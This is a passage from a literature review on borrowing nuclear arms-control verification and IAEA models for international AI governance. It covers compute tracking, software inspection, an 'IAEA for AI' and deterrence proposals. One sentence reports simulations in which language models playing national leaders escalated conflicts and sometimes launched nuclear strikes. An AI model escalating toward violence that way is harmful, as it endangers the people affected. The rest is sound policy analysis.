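The nuclear agreements take up about three pages of the case studies. Scharre and Lamberth say which missiles the INF Treaty banned but do not describe its inspections, and their case study of the NPT does not mention the IAEA. The fullest passage on verification is about the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. The Soviet Union, which had feared inspectors in 1946, wanted every seabed installation open to inspection. The United States replied that a nuclear installation there would be too large to hide, and it did not want to give Soviet inspectors access to its other military equipment. The two sides agreed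 to rely on their own observation.

This briefly answers one of the five questions for a close study, which is how states came to accept the checks. Scharre and Lamberth better address the question of which AI rules each method would serve, because they discuss drones, ships and nuclear command separately. They do not show how nuclear verifiers combined their methods, or how often those methods caught cheating. Baker's remark that no one had looked closely at verification fairly describes their study too, although they do more than mention the problem in passing.

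### Can states verify limits on software?

A common view is that existing methods of arms limitation cannot be applied to military AI. HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, argued in 2019 that AI based on machine learning has neither the physical qualities nor the transparent workings on which those methods depend. Scharre and Lamberth similarly note that a "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one, and that an observer who can see a vehicle's sensors still can't see its algorithm. But they suggest several ways around the difficulty, which the 2023 article's introduction groups into three: intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can observe, and limits on computing hardware.

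Intrusive inspections would let outside experts examine facilities, weapons and code. Like all inspections, they could reveal weaknesses to a rival, a concern that Lamberth and Scharre take from the same political scientists as Zaidi and Dafoe. Methods that check how a program behaves without exposing its contents might reduce this risk. The harder problem is that a state could change the software across its whole arsenal as soon as the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build another missile or enrichment plant.

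Scharre and Lamberth suggest two technical answers. Devices on the weapons could alert inspectors to any change in the software, or manufacturers could fix the permitted code in hardware, for example in read-only memory. They take the hardware idea from a 2021 study by Matthew Mittelsteadt that is entirely about verifying AI. Scharre and Lamberth also warn that constant monitoring could be dangerous, because a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and lead other states to assume the updating state was breaking the agreement.

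Nuclear inspectors also need to know what happens between visits, so the IAEA uses seals and cameras. Scharre and Lamberth do not discuss this experience, which could have provided evidence about how often monitoring devices fail and how inspectors respond. Without such evidence, they can say only that inspection will remain a weak option until someone solves the update problem.

Another approach is to restrict something that outsiders can see, rather than the software. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones use AI. Scharre and Lamberth have a nuclear precedent for this. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, although the real worry was the nuclear warheads, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. As a result, states also gave up some missiles with conventional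 warheads. They could have to give up much more to limit military AI if the only visible feature is one that ordinary weapons share.

Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts developed a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles had different warhead arrangements. Inspectors could check this hidden difference only because it had a physical effect they could measure.

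States could also set rules for AI behaviour that other states can observe. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of limiting how closely an unmanned warship may approach another vessel. Other navies could see a breach regardless of which algorithm caused it, although a software update could quickly change the ship's behaviour. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre recommended an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. A similar agreement was still only a proposal in the 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

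Rules on behaviour do not help when other states cannot observe the behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of AI in nuclear command, where a rival probably could not observe a violation. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. States evidently will make promises about AI that nobody can check, at least when each has its own reasons to keep them. Such promises may be worth having, but they do little to reassure a government that already suspects the other side.

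The last option is to restrict compute, the computing power behind AI. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls could work even if some chips slipped through, because a violator would need a great many. They also name two weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In one test of image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. A trained model also needs much less compute to run than it took to train, and people can copy it. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked online in 2023 despite Meta's attempts to limit access.

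Much of their discussion of compute is about denial rather than verification. They describe American export controls that keep advanced chips from China, and want the United States and its allies to keep control of the key points in the supply chain. Such controls may slow a rival, but they do not show how it uses the chips it has. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, because a rival could see them as an attempt to lock in an American lead, as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

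These options show that the common view is too broad. It is still true that a single visit cannot verify a limit that exists only in software, because the host can change the software afterwards. But states can limit something else instead, or may one day be able to monitor the software continuously. Most of the evidence for these options is about what could be built. Only limits on visible features have a long record in arms control, and that record comes from missiles.

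Fujimoto and Benz are more pessimistic. They write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no equivalent method exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. They cite simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated conflicts unpredictably and sometimes launched nuclear strikes, and argue that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if states handed such decisions to AI.

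But this is a stricter standard than nuclear verification had to meet. Inspectors used the neutron detector to identify which missile was in front of them. The treaty did not require them to predict whether a commander would fire it. An AI agreement could likewise limit how many systems of a given kind a state has, or where it uses them, without requiring anyone to predict what each system would do. Such an agreement would leave the danger of accidents in place, as missile treaties did.

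Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring compute, but only for military AI. They think this would be less contentious than monitoring the whole industry. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that compute may track risk more closely in military uses. But they note that defence contractors already work with leading AI companies, so a model trained in a civilian data centre may end up in a weapon. They compare military AI with biological weapons, where the 1972 convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the mix of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the dual-use nature of biology, and expect military AI to be harder still, partly because it is so difficult to tell from civilian AI. Monitors who watched only declared military computing would therefore need to learn what civilian data centres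 were training, which would bring back much of the intrusion that Fujimoto and Benz want to avoid.

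## Policy proposals modelled on nuclear institutions

Some writers propose AI governance modelled on nuclear institutions and strategies, such as the IAEA, the NPT and nuclear deterrence. Nearly all of these proposals would fail unless somebody could find out what AI developers were doing, but few of the writers look closely at how nuclear inspectors gathered information.

### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

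In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority that would oversee every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Companies could begin by adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

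The post has one sentence on how the authority might detect violations, suggesting that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". It does not discuss how the IAEA works. Altman and his co-authors also argue that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But their proposed authority would face much the same problem, since it would have to find any unreported large project. The proposal exempts small projects, but this makes the search easier only if large ones are hard to hide.

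The proposed authority would also do more than the IAEA does. IAEA safeguards check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's separate safety standards aim to prevent accidents, but each state oversees its own plants. Member states have resisted binding international safety rules, partly because a legal minimum would be hard to improve later (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Public opinion puts some pressure on states instead, because people may suspect that a state that refuses a safety review has something to hide. Cha (2024) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA's safety work. Safety standards are a natural model for rules on testing AI systems, but they offer little evidence about how to catch a state that conceals a project.

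*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four international bodies that might be useful. The one most like the IAEA would set safety standards for advanced AI, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. The least intrusive check would be for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive check would examine whether a country has adopted good rules, as bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization do. The most intrusive would be to search for large data centres and inspect them, which Ho and colleagues call "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". They expect states to be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

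"An IAEA for AI" could mean any of these. Auditing a country's regulator might be enough among states that all want safe AI and only doubt each other's competence, but not between rivals who suspect each other of cheating. Ho and colleagues think such rivals would probably have to negotiate the checks instead of relying on national technical means. They warn that these negotiations are always difficult and often fail, citing the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. They do not examine how any nuclear agreement overcame this difficulty.

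*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers the IAEA's double mission to promote nuclear technology and to control it. Help with civil nuclear power gave states without nuclear weapons something in return for accepting inspections, and access to advanced AI could serve the same purpose. Such an offer may persuade states to accept inspections, but it does not make the inspections effective. The help may also spread the skills that inspectors worry about, and Law and Ho cite research on IAEA assistance and proliferation. According to Hatz, they think copying any single institution would be inappropriate.

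### Objections to copying the IAEA

In 2023 many of the people who called for such an agency worked in AI, while several nuclear specialists advised against it. CIRSD, a think tank, names Altman, Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the supporters, and Ian Stewart and Matt Korda among the nuclear specialists who disagreed.

Many critics point out that AI is software, which inspectors cannot measure the way they weigh uranium. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is intangible and, with open-source models, increasingly hard to contain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the nuclear analogy may inflate expectations about how far governments can control the spread of models. The usual reply is that outsiders can monitor the chips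 and electricity needed for training, but even perfect records of chips would not reveal the theft of a finished model.

AI also changes faster than international bodies usually act, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging, since the IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading states could move first on urgent risks. A rule that counts chips may outlast a rule about particular capabilities, but it also needs regular revision, because the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast.

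Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. I do not think this difference alone is a serious obstacle to inspection.

The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, because the state that signs the agreement makes the owner cooperate. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) even see private ownership as an advantage, since courts and regulators can punish a company more easily than anyone can punish a state. They doubt this advantage will last, because they expect governments to take more control as AI becomes more powerful.

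Critics also say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI the way they did on that of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Ho and colleagues propose an expert commission, similar to the UN's climate panel, to build such agreement. But the failure of the Baruch Plan in the 1940s suggests that a shared sense of danger is not enough, since everyone could already see what the bomb did.

Another common objection to the model is that the IAEA has weak enforcement powers. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, examines cases in which states broke the rules or were accused of doing so. The IAEA found that Iran had violated its obligations, but could only report this to the UN Security Council. After sanctions, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a deal, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Wasil also discusses the Organisation for the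 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar design. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW opened no official investigation.

Wasil still thinks that inspectors are worth having, because they give governments information they can trust. Even an AI agreement that held for only a few decades could give researchers time to learn how to build advanced systems safely. Aviation also offers a model for enforcing rules without the Security Council. Ho and colleagues note that states refuse flights from jurisdictions that lack international certification, and suggest that they could refuse AI imports on similar grounds. This would put pressure on a country that wants to sell AI abroad, but not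 on one building a secret system for its own use.

### The IAEA's tools one by one

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. It assesses how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want to adopt it and how soon it could be ready. Krawec observes that critics, by contrast, often reject the IAEA model at the level of the whole organisation.

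IAEA analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news and trade data. Krawec thinks that this cross-checking is what makes the system work, and discusses three of the tools at length:

- An internal database gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. Software collects and tags new items twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard them. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
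- A voluntary scheme lets states report more than they have to, such as extra trade data. AI companies could likewise publish more about misuse, audits and safety tests. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on the companies' goodwill.
- An inventory lists all nuclear material at a site by type, quantity, form and location. The AI version would be a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three, because only an authority with legal powers could demand it.

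A public database is the easiest tool to build, but it is poorly suited to catching a determined cheat because it can't reveal what a developer has kept out of public view. At the IAEA, it supplements declarations and inspections, without which its users would have much less to check it against. Krawec is one of the few writers on an "IAEA for AI" to explain how the nuclear tools operate. But the discussion of these tools doesn't cover which violations each one exposed or missed, so it is better evidence that they could be adapted than that they would work.

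### Five agreements compared

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares international arrangements for nuclear security (the IAEA and the START treaties), chemical weapons (the OPCW), biological weapons (the Biological Weapons Convention) and coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods (the Wassenaar Arrangement). For each arrangement, it describes the purpose, the powers, how members make decisions and at least one case of suspected cheating. The first lesson it draws is that verification is essential.

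Wasil and colleagues draw their main evidence from the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks formal verification. In 1973 the Soviet Union began a biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people and remained hidden until a scientist defected in 1989. Wasil and colleagues contrast the convention with the IAEA and the OPCW, which have inspection powers.

The two cases are more alike than they look, because an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, so in both cases the news came from outside the verification system. The difference is that IAEA inspectors could then go to Iran and establish what had happened. The comparison is therefore better evidence that inspections can confirm a suspicion than that they can discover a secret programme. Wasil and colleagues also chose cases in which something went wrong, and these cannot show how often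 each system succeeds.

Their account of why the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001 is also inconsistent. In the case study, American officials thought the checks were too weak to catch cheating, while in the lessons they feared exposing proprietary information. Both may be true, but they have opposite implications for AI, because giving inspectors more access would make cheating easier to detect and proprietary information harder to protect.

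Wasil and colleagues say more about nuclear verification than most writers who propose institutions. They explain, for example, that the first START treaty let American and Russian inspectors make routine visits, as well as short-notice visits to suspect sites. Inspectors also monitored certain facilities around the clock and searched every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. But Wasil and colleagues give each agreement's verification measures only about a paragraph, and they leave the design of verification methods for AI to future work.

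### NPT+ and limits on the great powers

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the IAEA is a misleading example because it mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. They therefore treat nonproliferation and verified limits on the great powers as separate options.

Under the nonproliferation option, called "NPT+", a few states would keep the most advanced AI and prevent others from acquiring it. These states would also agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else, perhaps by letting them use advanced models over the internet without possessing them.

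NPT+ would need less intrusive checks than most alternatives because tracking goods that cross a border is easier than watching what happens inside a country. States also have less reason to cheat, since the tenth country to acquire a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. The nuclear version has spread widely, with safeguards agreements in force in 191 states in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

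However, NPT+ would leave the leading developers largely unchecked. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it would be enough only if the risks levelled off. They think this happened with nuclear weapons, because a country that could retaliate after any attack gained little from one more warhead. If a slightly better AI system is always worth some extra danger, the leading developers will keep cutting corners on safety. NPT+ would also be hard to sustain if ordinary businesses needed the same chips as advanced AI.

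The NPT+ proposal cites several export control arrangements as precedents and says that the Wassenaar Arrangement is generally regarded as very successful. Wasil and colleagues view it less favourably, reporting that it has no inspection or enforcement powers and that Russia has used the consensus requirement to obstruct updates to the control lists. Because the arrangement has so little power to check its members, it is weak evidence that NPT+ could work without close monitoring.

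The alternative is to verify limits on everyone, including the great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that anyone designing such a plan must compare how long a violation takes to discover with how long the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. Other states must also be able to stop the violator before it gains that advantage, and must not end up worse off if the agreement collapses. Unlike Zaidi and Dafoe, they quote the 1946 consultants' argument against relying on inspection. They add that some AI capabilities may be harder to declare than weapons, because a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, while explosives are just as useful after an inspector has counted them.

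Their main historical claim is that there is no clear precedent for great powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They support this with a list of arms control treaties since 1868 that briefly describes how each was verified. The list has some important gaps. It gives only national technical means for START I and New START, although both treaties also provided for on-site inspections. It also omits the test bans of 1963 and 1974, which restricted a step in warhead development.

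None of these treaties is a clear counterexample to the claim. The START treaties limited the number of weapons, and the two test bans still allowed underground tests. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring, and the START inspections suggest that this is overstated.

### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the idea behind *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that a single international body should control the dangerous technology. It would control the supply of advanced chips or other essential inputs, so nobody could build the most powerful AI without it. Inspectors would only have to make sure that no state or company had enough chips for a rival project, rather than work out whether a national training run was permitted.

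AI may suit a monopoly better than nuclear technology did. If the leading developer's advantage keeps growing, a shared international project might get so far ahead that nobody would try to catch up. To reassure states that feared losing control, the project could require several governments to approve each large training run. It could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them.

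The case for lighter monitoring depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a large and visible stock of chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest systems helped people make biological weapons, the world would need some form of global verification anyway. Governments never created an international nuclear monopoly, so there is no evidence from the nuclear case on whether monitoring one would be easier in practice. States might also fear that a rival would take over the international body, as Soviet officials feared in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option, but think it is too early to say which option would work best.

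### AI chips as the new uranium

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the programme that Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in 1953. As Hatz describes it, members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and limiting non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips.

Each commitment would require different evidence. Members would need to know whether the others enforced their own regulations, and exporters would need to know where their chips ended up. Export records might help track the chips, but they contain little about how a government supervises its own companies. Hatz lists O'Keefe among the writers who stress how difficult AI is to verify.

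Sastry and colleagues (2024) explicitly draw the underlying comparison between chips and uranium. According to Hatz, they argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is a physical product and only a few companies can make it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. They also discuss a register of every advanced chip, and report that some analysts think it might be surprisingly feasible.

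Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the nuclear comparison. They note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a trained model to the world has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz concludes that Sastry and colleagues mainly adapt the logic of controlling an essential input. That logic explains why someone would want to keep accounts of chips, but it isn't evidence that the accounts would be accurate. Nuclear inspectors' experience of finding missing or undeclared material would be more informative.

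### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) model their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on nuclear strategy rather than nuclear institutions. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could attack the other without expecting a devastating reply. As Hatz explains MAIM, rivals would be able to attack each other's essential AI infrastructure, and this threat would deter any of them from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

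MAIM doesn't need a treaty, but it does require rivals to see each other's projects. A government can't threaten a data centre it doesn't know about, and it has to act before the project succeeds. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding, because a country that relies on retaliation has to know it has been attacked but doesn't have to follow every stage of its rival's research. When the United States did need to know how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, its estimate was badly wrong.

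Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend comparing discovery time with completion time for treaties, and the same comparison applies to MAIM. States could improve the odds of timely discovery by adopting a rule like the one in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned deliberate concealment that would interfere with national technical means. A similar rule for AI would keep large data centres visible and vulnerable. In 1946 Soviet officials objected to inspection because it would help an enemy choose targets. Under MAIM, states would have to accept that exposure because the threat of sabotage depends on it.

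A government that can see a rival's data centre may still not know whether the owner is serving ordinary customers or training a dangerous system. Baum and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, suggest using deterrence for nearly the opposite purpose: threats of retaliation could protect essential AI infrastructure from attack. If both kinds of threat were credible, a government that mistook a commercial training run for a bid for dominance could start a war by trying to stop it.

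## What literature reviews show, and why verification was left out

Baker supported the claim of a gap with only three examples. A systematic review is a better test, and Hatz completed one in August 2025, more than two years after Baker's study appeared. Hatz searched for all research that draws lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, not for a gap in any part of it.

### How Hatz searched

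Hatz searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv, and the open web for journal articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs in English. The search paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". Hatz read the titles, abstracts and introductions of the results and found more works in the reference lists of those that qualified.

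Hatz reviewed 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

These rules affect what we can learn about verification from the review. Dropping works that mention the nuclear case only in passing should make close studies look more common than they are. But the last exclusion may have removed some writing on how to check a ban on autonomous weapons. Hatz's example search terms include neither "verification" nor "safeguards", but this probably matters little, since a study of nuclear inspections would almost certainly mention the IAEA or arms control. Hatz does not report how many results the search returned.

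Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. One group covers the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it. Another covers international security and strategy, including a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending more on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A third covers international institutions and agreements, such as an "IAEA for AI".

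The last group is about safety regulation within a single country, and Hatz finds it relatively new and quite optimistic. It covers regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, liability law and accident reporting. One proposal, based on a principle from nuclear safety, would require developers to show that they are keeping certain risks below a set threshold. The optimism is reasonable where a regulator has power over the companies it inspects, but these studies contain little about how inspectors could get into a rival state's facilities.

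### One study out of 43

Hatz calls verification "a dominant theme" in the proposals for institutions and agreements, and cites seven works that stress how hard AI would be to verify. Far fewer works examine how nuclear agreements were verified.

How many works qualify depends on the counting rule. If we count only works whose main evidence is how governments or inspectors checked compliance with an international nuclear agreement, then only Baker's qualifies, going by Hatz's descriptions. Hatz does not list the 43 works separately from background reading, but the result seems to be the same for the full list of 59 references. Baker's title is also the only one in that list that contains the word "verification".

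If we loosen the rule to include works that make one feature of nuclear verification a large part of their argument, we can add Hickey (2024), who draws on the INF Treaty to argue that AI developers should make permitted systems easier to tell from restricted ones. Including studies of how inspection bodies dealt with suspected cheating adds one by Wasil and one by Wasil and colleagues, for a total of at least four. All these counts are based on titles and summaries, so they could miss a long discussion of inspections in a work about something else.

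Krawec's 2026 study of the IAEA's tools would probably meet even the strict rule, but it came too late for the review. Other recent work still has a different focus. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls IAEA safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance and uses them as a case study, but it assesses whether the system is accountable and fair, not how much cheating inspectors catch. It rates accountability as strong and objects that five states with nuclear weapons prohibit others from having them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, quotes Baker's conclusion when discussing existing verification systems.

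### What researchers use the analogy for

Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the nuclear analogy for concepts, warnings and precedents for ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. The concepts also help researchers say precisely how AI differs from nuclear technology, and the early plans for atomic energy make it easier to discuss an international monopoly on computing power.

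A writer can use the analogy in all these ways without knowing how a nuclear inspection works. The details matter mainly to someone who wants to copy a method, such as keeping accounts of a dangerous material. This may partly explain why so few works studied inspections, although Hatz does not suggest it.

Hatz also finds that the choice of nuclear cases has changed. Early studies often looked at the 1940s, or used nuclear strategy to discuss military AI. More recent ones tend to look at the IAEA, the NPT and later arms control treaties. Hatz thinks the shift reflects the rapid development of AI, and warns that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it.

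Later cases include inspections to study, which the 1940s did not, but research has not moved steadily from the 1940s to the later cases. Hatz reports that Nindler (2019) and Chesterman (2021) had already discussed the IAEA as a model for AI, and that Boudreaux and colleagues returned to the Baruch Plan in 2025. Researchers were therefore discussing the IAEA several years before Baker wrote, but they did not examine its inspections closely.

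### Two earlier reports on verifying AI

Baker's claim would be wrong if someone had already published a close study of nuclear verification for people working on AI. The most plausible candidates are two earlier reports on verification and AI. Neither appears in Hatz's references.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines how AI developers could provide evidence for their claims. A user might want to know whether a translation service keeps documents private, and a company might want to know whether its competitors are cutting corners on safety. The paper's ten recommendations include rewarding people who find flaws in a system, researching outside audits, and measuring in detail the computing power used in a single project.

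Brundage and colleagues discuss arms control in an appendix. They give nearly the same conditions for success as Scharre and Lamberth's later study, which is unsurprising, since Paul Scharre contributed to both. They also call hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second and has to be made from physical materials that inspectors could count and track. But Brundage and colleagues describe this discussion as exploratory and say it is unclear what hardware-based verification would look like for arms control.

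Brundage and colleagues begin to answer only one of the five questions for a close study, which is what AI rule the verification methods would serve. They suggest that states could track the hardware in autonomous weapons. They list limits on nuclear weapons among the successes of arms control but don't explain how anyone verified them.

Mittelsteadt (2021) comes closer in *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Mittelsteadt observed that "few practical verification mechanisms have been proposed" and set out to suggest some. The report concentrates on rules about what AI may control in a machine such as a military drone. For example, a rule might require a human to make the decision to fire.

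Under Mittelsteadt's main proposal, the drone's owner would keep some parts of its software secret, and inspectors would assume that those parts might run AI. The owner would open other parts to inspection, including the one that releases weapons, and inspectors would trace where that part gets its commands. If a secret part could send a command to fire, they could not rule out control by AI. If only a human operator could send one, through parts they had examined, the drone would count as compliant, and they would not need to read the rest of the code.

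The owner could still change the software after the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the code. Even a small change to the code produces a very different hash, so inspectors could detect tampering on their next visit without keeping a copy of the code. Between visits, a sensor on the drone could monitor the electromagnetic radiation that its computers give off and report unfamiliar patterns. A similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt cautions that worn circuits or nearby power lines might also change the pattern.

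Mittelsteadt describes which methods inspectors would use, how these would fit together and which AI rule they would serve. He also explains that states might accept such inspections because they would reveal only part of the software. However, this system is hypothetical, and the report's historical evidence is limited to a few remarks, such as Paul Nitze's standard of detecting violations in time to respond. Mittelsteadt also notes that the United States was still working to comply with the chemical weapons treaty decades later, which he takes as a sign that slow and difficult changes are possible. The report doesn't examine nuclear inspections or show how often any verification system caught cheating.

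Baker's claim is consistent with both reports because it is specifically about the nuclear analogy. Some people had thought carefully about verifying AI agreements in general before 2023.

### Why so few people looked closely

None of these authors explains why they did not study nuclear verification in detail, so any explanation is an inference from what they wrote and when they wrote it.

The simplest explanation for the neglect of verification is that the field was small. Hatz names six detailed historical studies of particular nuclear cases, periods or treaties, and only three came out before Baker's. Those three covered Leo Szilard, the Baruch Plan and wartime secrecy. Only 19 of Hatz's 59 references date from before 2023, and several of those are background reading. With so few researchers, most aspects of nuclear history had received one detailed study or none. The neglect of verification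 was therefore less unusual than the word "gap" suggests, although it is still odd that researchers who called verification a central difficulty chose other subjects first.

Researchers may have left out verification because they were asking whether states would agree to control AI, rather than how states would verify compliance. Scharre and Lamberth wrote that their key question was why arms control "succeeds in some instances and not others". That led them to compare many weapons briefly instead of studying one inspection system in depth. Zaidi and Dafoe wanted to know who supports international control and why.

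But this question leads back to verification, because states may refuse an agreement they cannot check. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had already listed the ability to check compliance as a condition for successful arms control. Baker began from much the same concern, that an agreement might be infeasible because nobody could verify it. The question better explains where the earlier authors started than why they did not go further.

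Researchers may also have neglected nuclear verification because they doubted that anyone could inspect military software, and so saw little use in studying how inspectors measured uranium. Mittelsteadt reports that many experts thought inspectors would need access to all of a weapon's software, which no military was likely to allow, and that people often dismissed such inspections as too difficult to be worthwhile. Hatz finds that where formal verification looks intractable, researchers draw on other nuclear lessons, such as norms and the role of expert communities.

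Fujimoto and Benz show how this can happen. They do not think researchers can yet explain how AI models work internally well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. They also suggest it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Such measures can be useful, but someone who favours them has less need to know how inspectors enforced a limit.

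However, pessimism was far from universal. Lamberth and Scharre wrote that states could verify limits on military software by "a variety of possible methods", and Mittelsteadt designed several. Like the pessimists, they did not examine nuclear inspections closely.

Thin records are a weaker explanation for the neglect of verification. Baker calls the study's account of verification negotiations "relatively light and non-comprehensive", because detailed public sources on the informal talks seem not to exist. But Baker also cites three-volume histories of the talks on both the standard safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. At most, the missing records make it harder to learn how states came to accept the checks, not which methods they used. Researchers would also usually discover that the records were thin only after they started looking.

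A more plausible reason for leaving out verification is that the people who knew about nuclear inspections and those who wrote about AI belonged to different professions. Baker asked John Carlson, who had been publishing on safeguards since the 1990s, for feedback on the study. In 2026, Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, were still calling for AI researchers and arms control experts to start working together.

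The knowledge was public, so the separation between the two fields probably mattered mainly because it affected which questions people thought of and which they considered worth months of work. A safeguards specialist had little reason to explain seals and material accounts to AI researchers who had not asked, and AI researchers may not have known how much there was to ask.

There was also no detailed proposal for an AI rule that resembled a nuclear one. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had given researchers a specific rule to consider since 2014, but banning certain software has little in common with accounting for uranium. Brundage and colleagues raised the idea of tracking chips in 2020 but did not design a way to do it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published a technical proposal for monitoring the chips that developers use to train large models. Baker was working on the nuclear study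 at the same time and relied on Shavit's proposal to connect the study to AI. The IAEA's experience was much more obviously useful once the task was to keep track of a large stock of valuable hardware.

The study's acknowledgements support this explanation. Baker thanks Shavit and other researchers working on the governance of computing power, and thanks Jade Leung for help in choosing the research question. Leung had contributed to the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. The idea of studying nuclear verification therefore seems to have come from people who wanted to govern AI through its hardware rather than from nuclear specialists.

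Even so, researchers could have started without an AI rule. Most of Baker's study is about nuclear methods, results and negotiations, which somebody could have written about years earlier. The lack of a suitable rule also doesn't fully explain the shortage of close studies, because they stayed rare after 2023. Of Hatz's 59 references, 40 date from 2023 or later, but Baker's is still the only one that meets the strict rule. Delay is probably part of the reason, since research takes time and both Krawec and the nuclear specialist Ankit Panda published relevant work in 2026. The divide between the two professions probably also kept the number low, because a proposal to track chips gives AI researchers a reason to learn about safeguards but not the knowledge of how they work.

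## The nuclear verification record in Baker's case study

Baker asked how nuclear verifiers worked, how often they missed violations, and what governments demanded before letting them in. The study's conclusions about AI depend on the answers, so the nuclear findings are worth checking separately.

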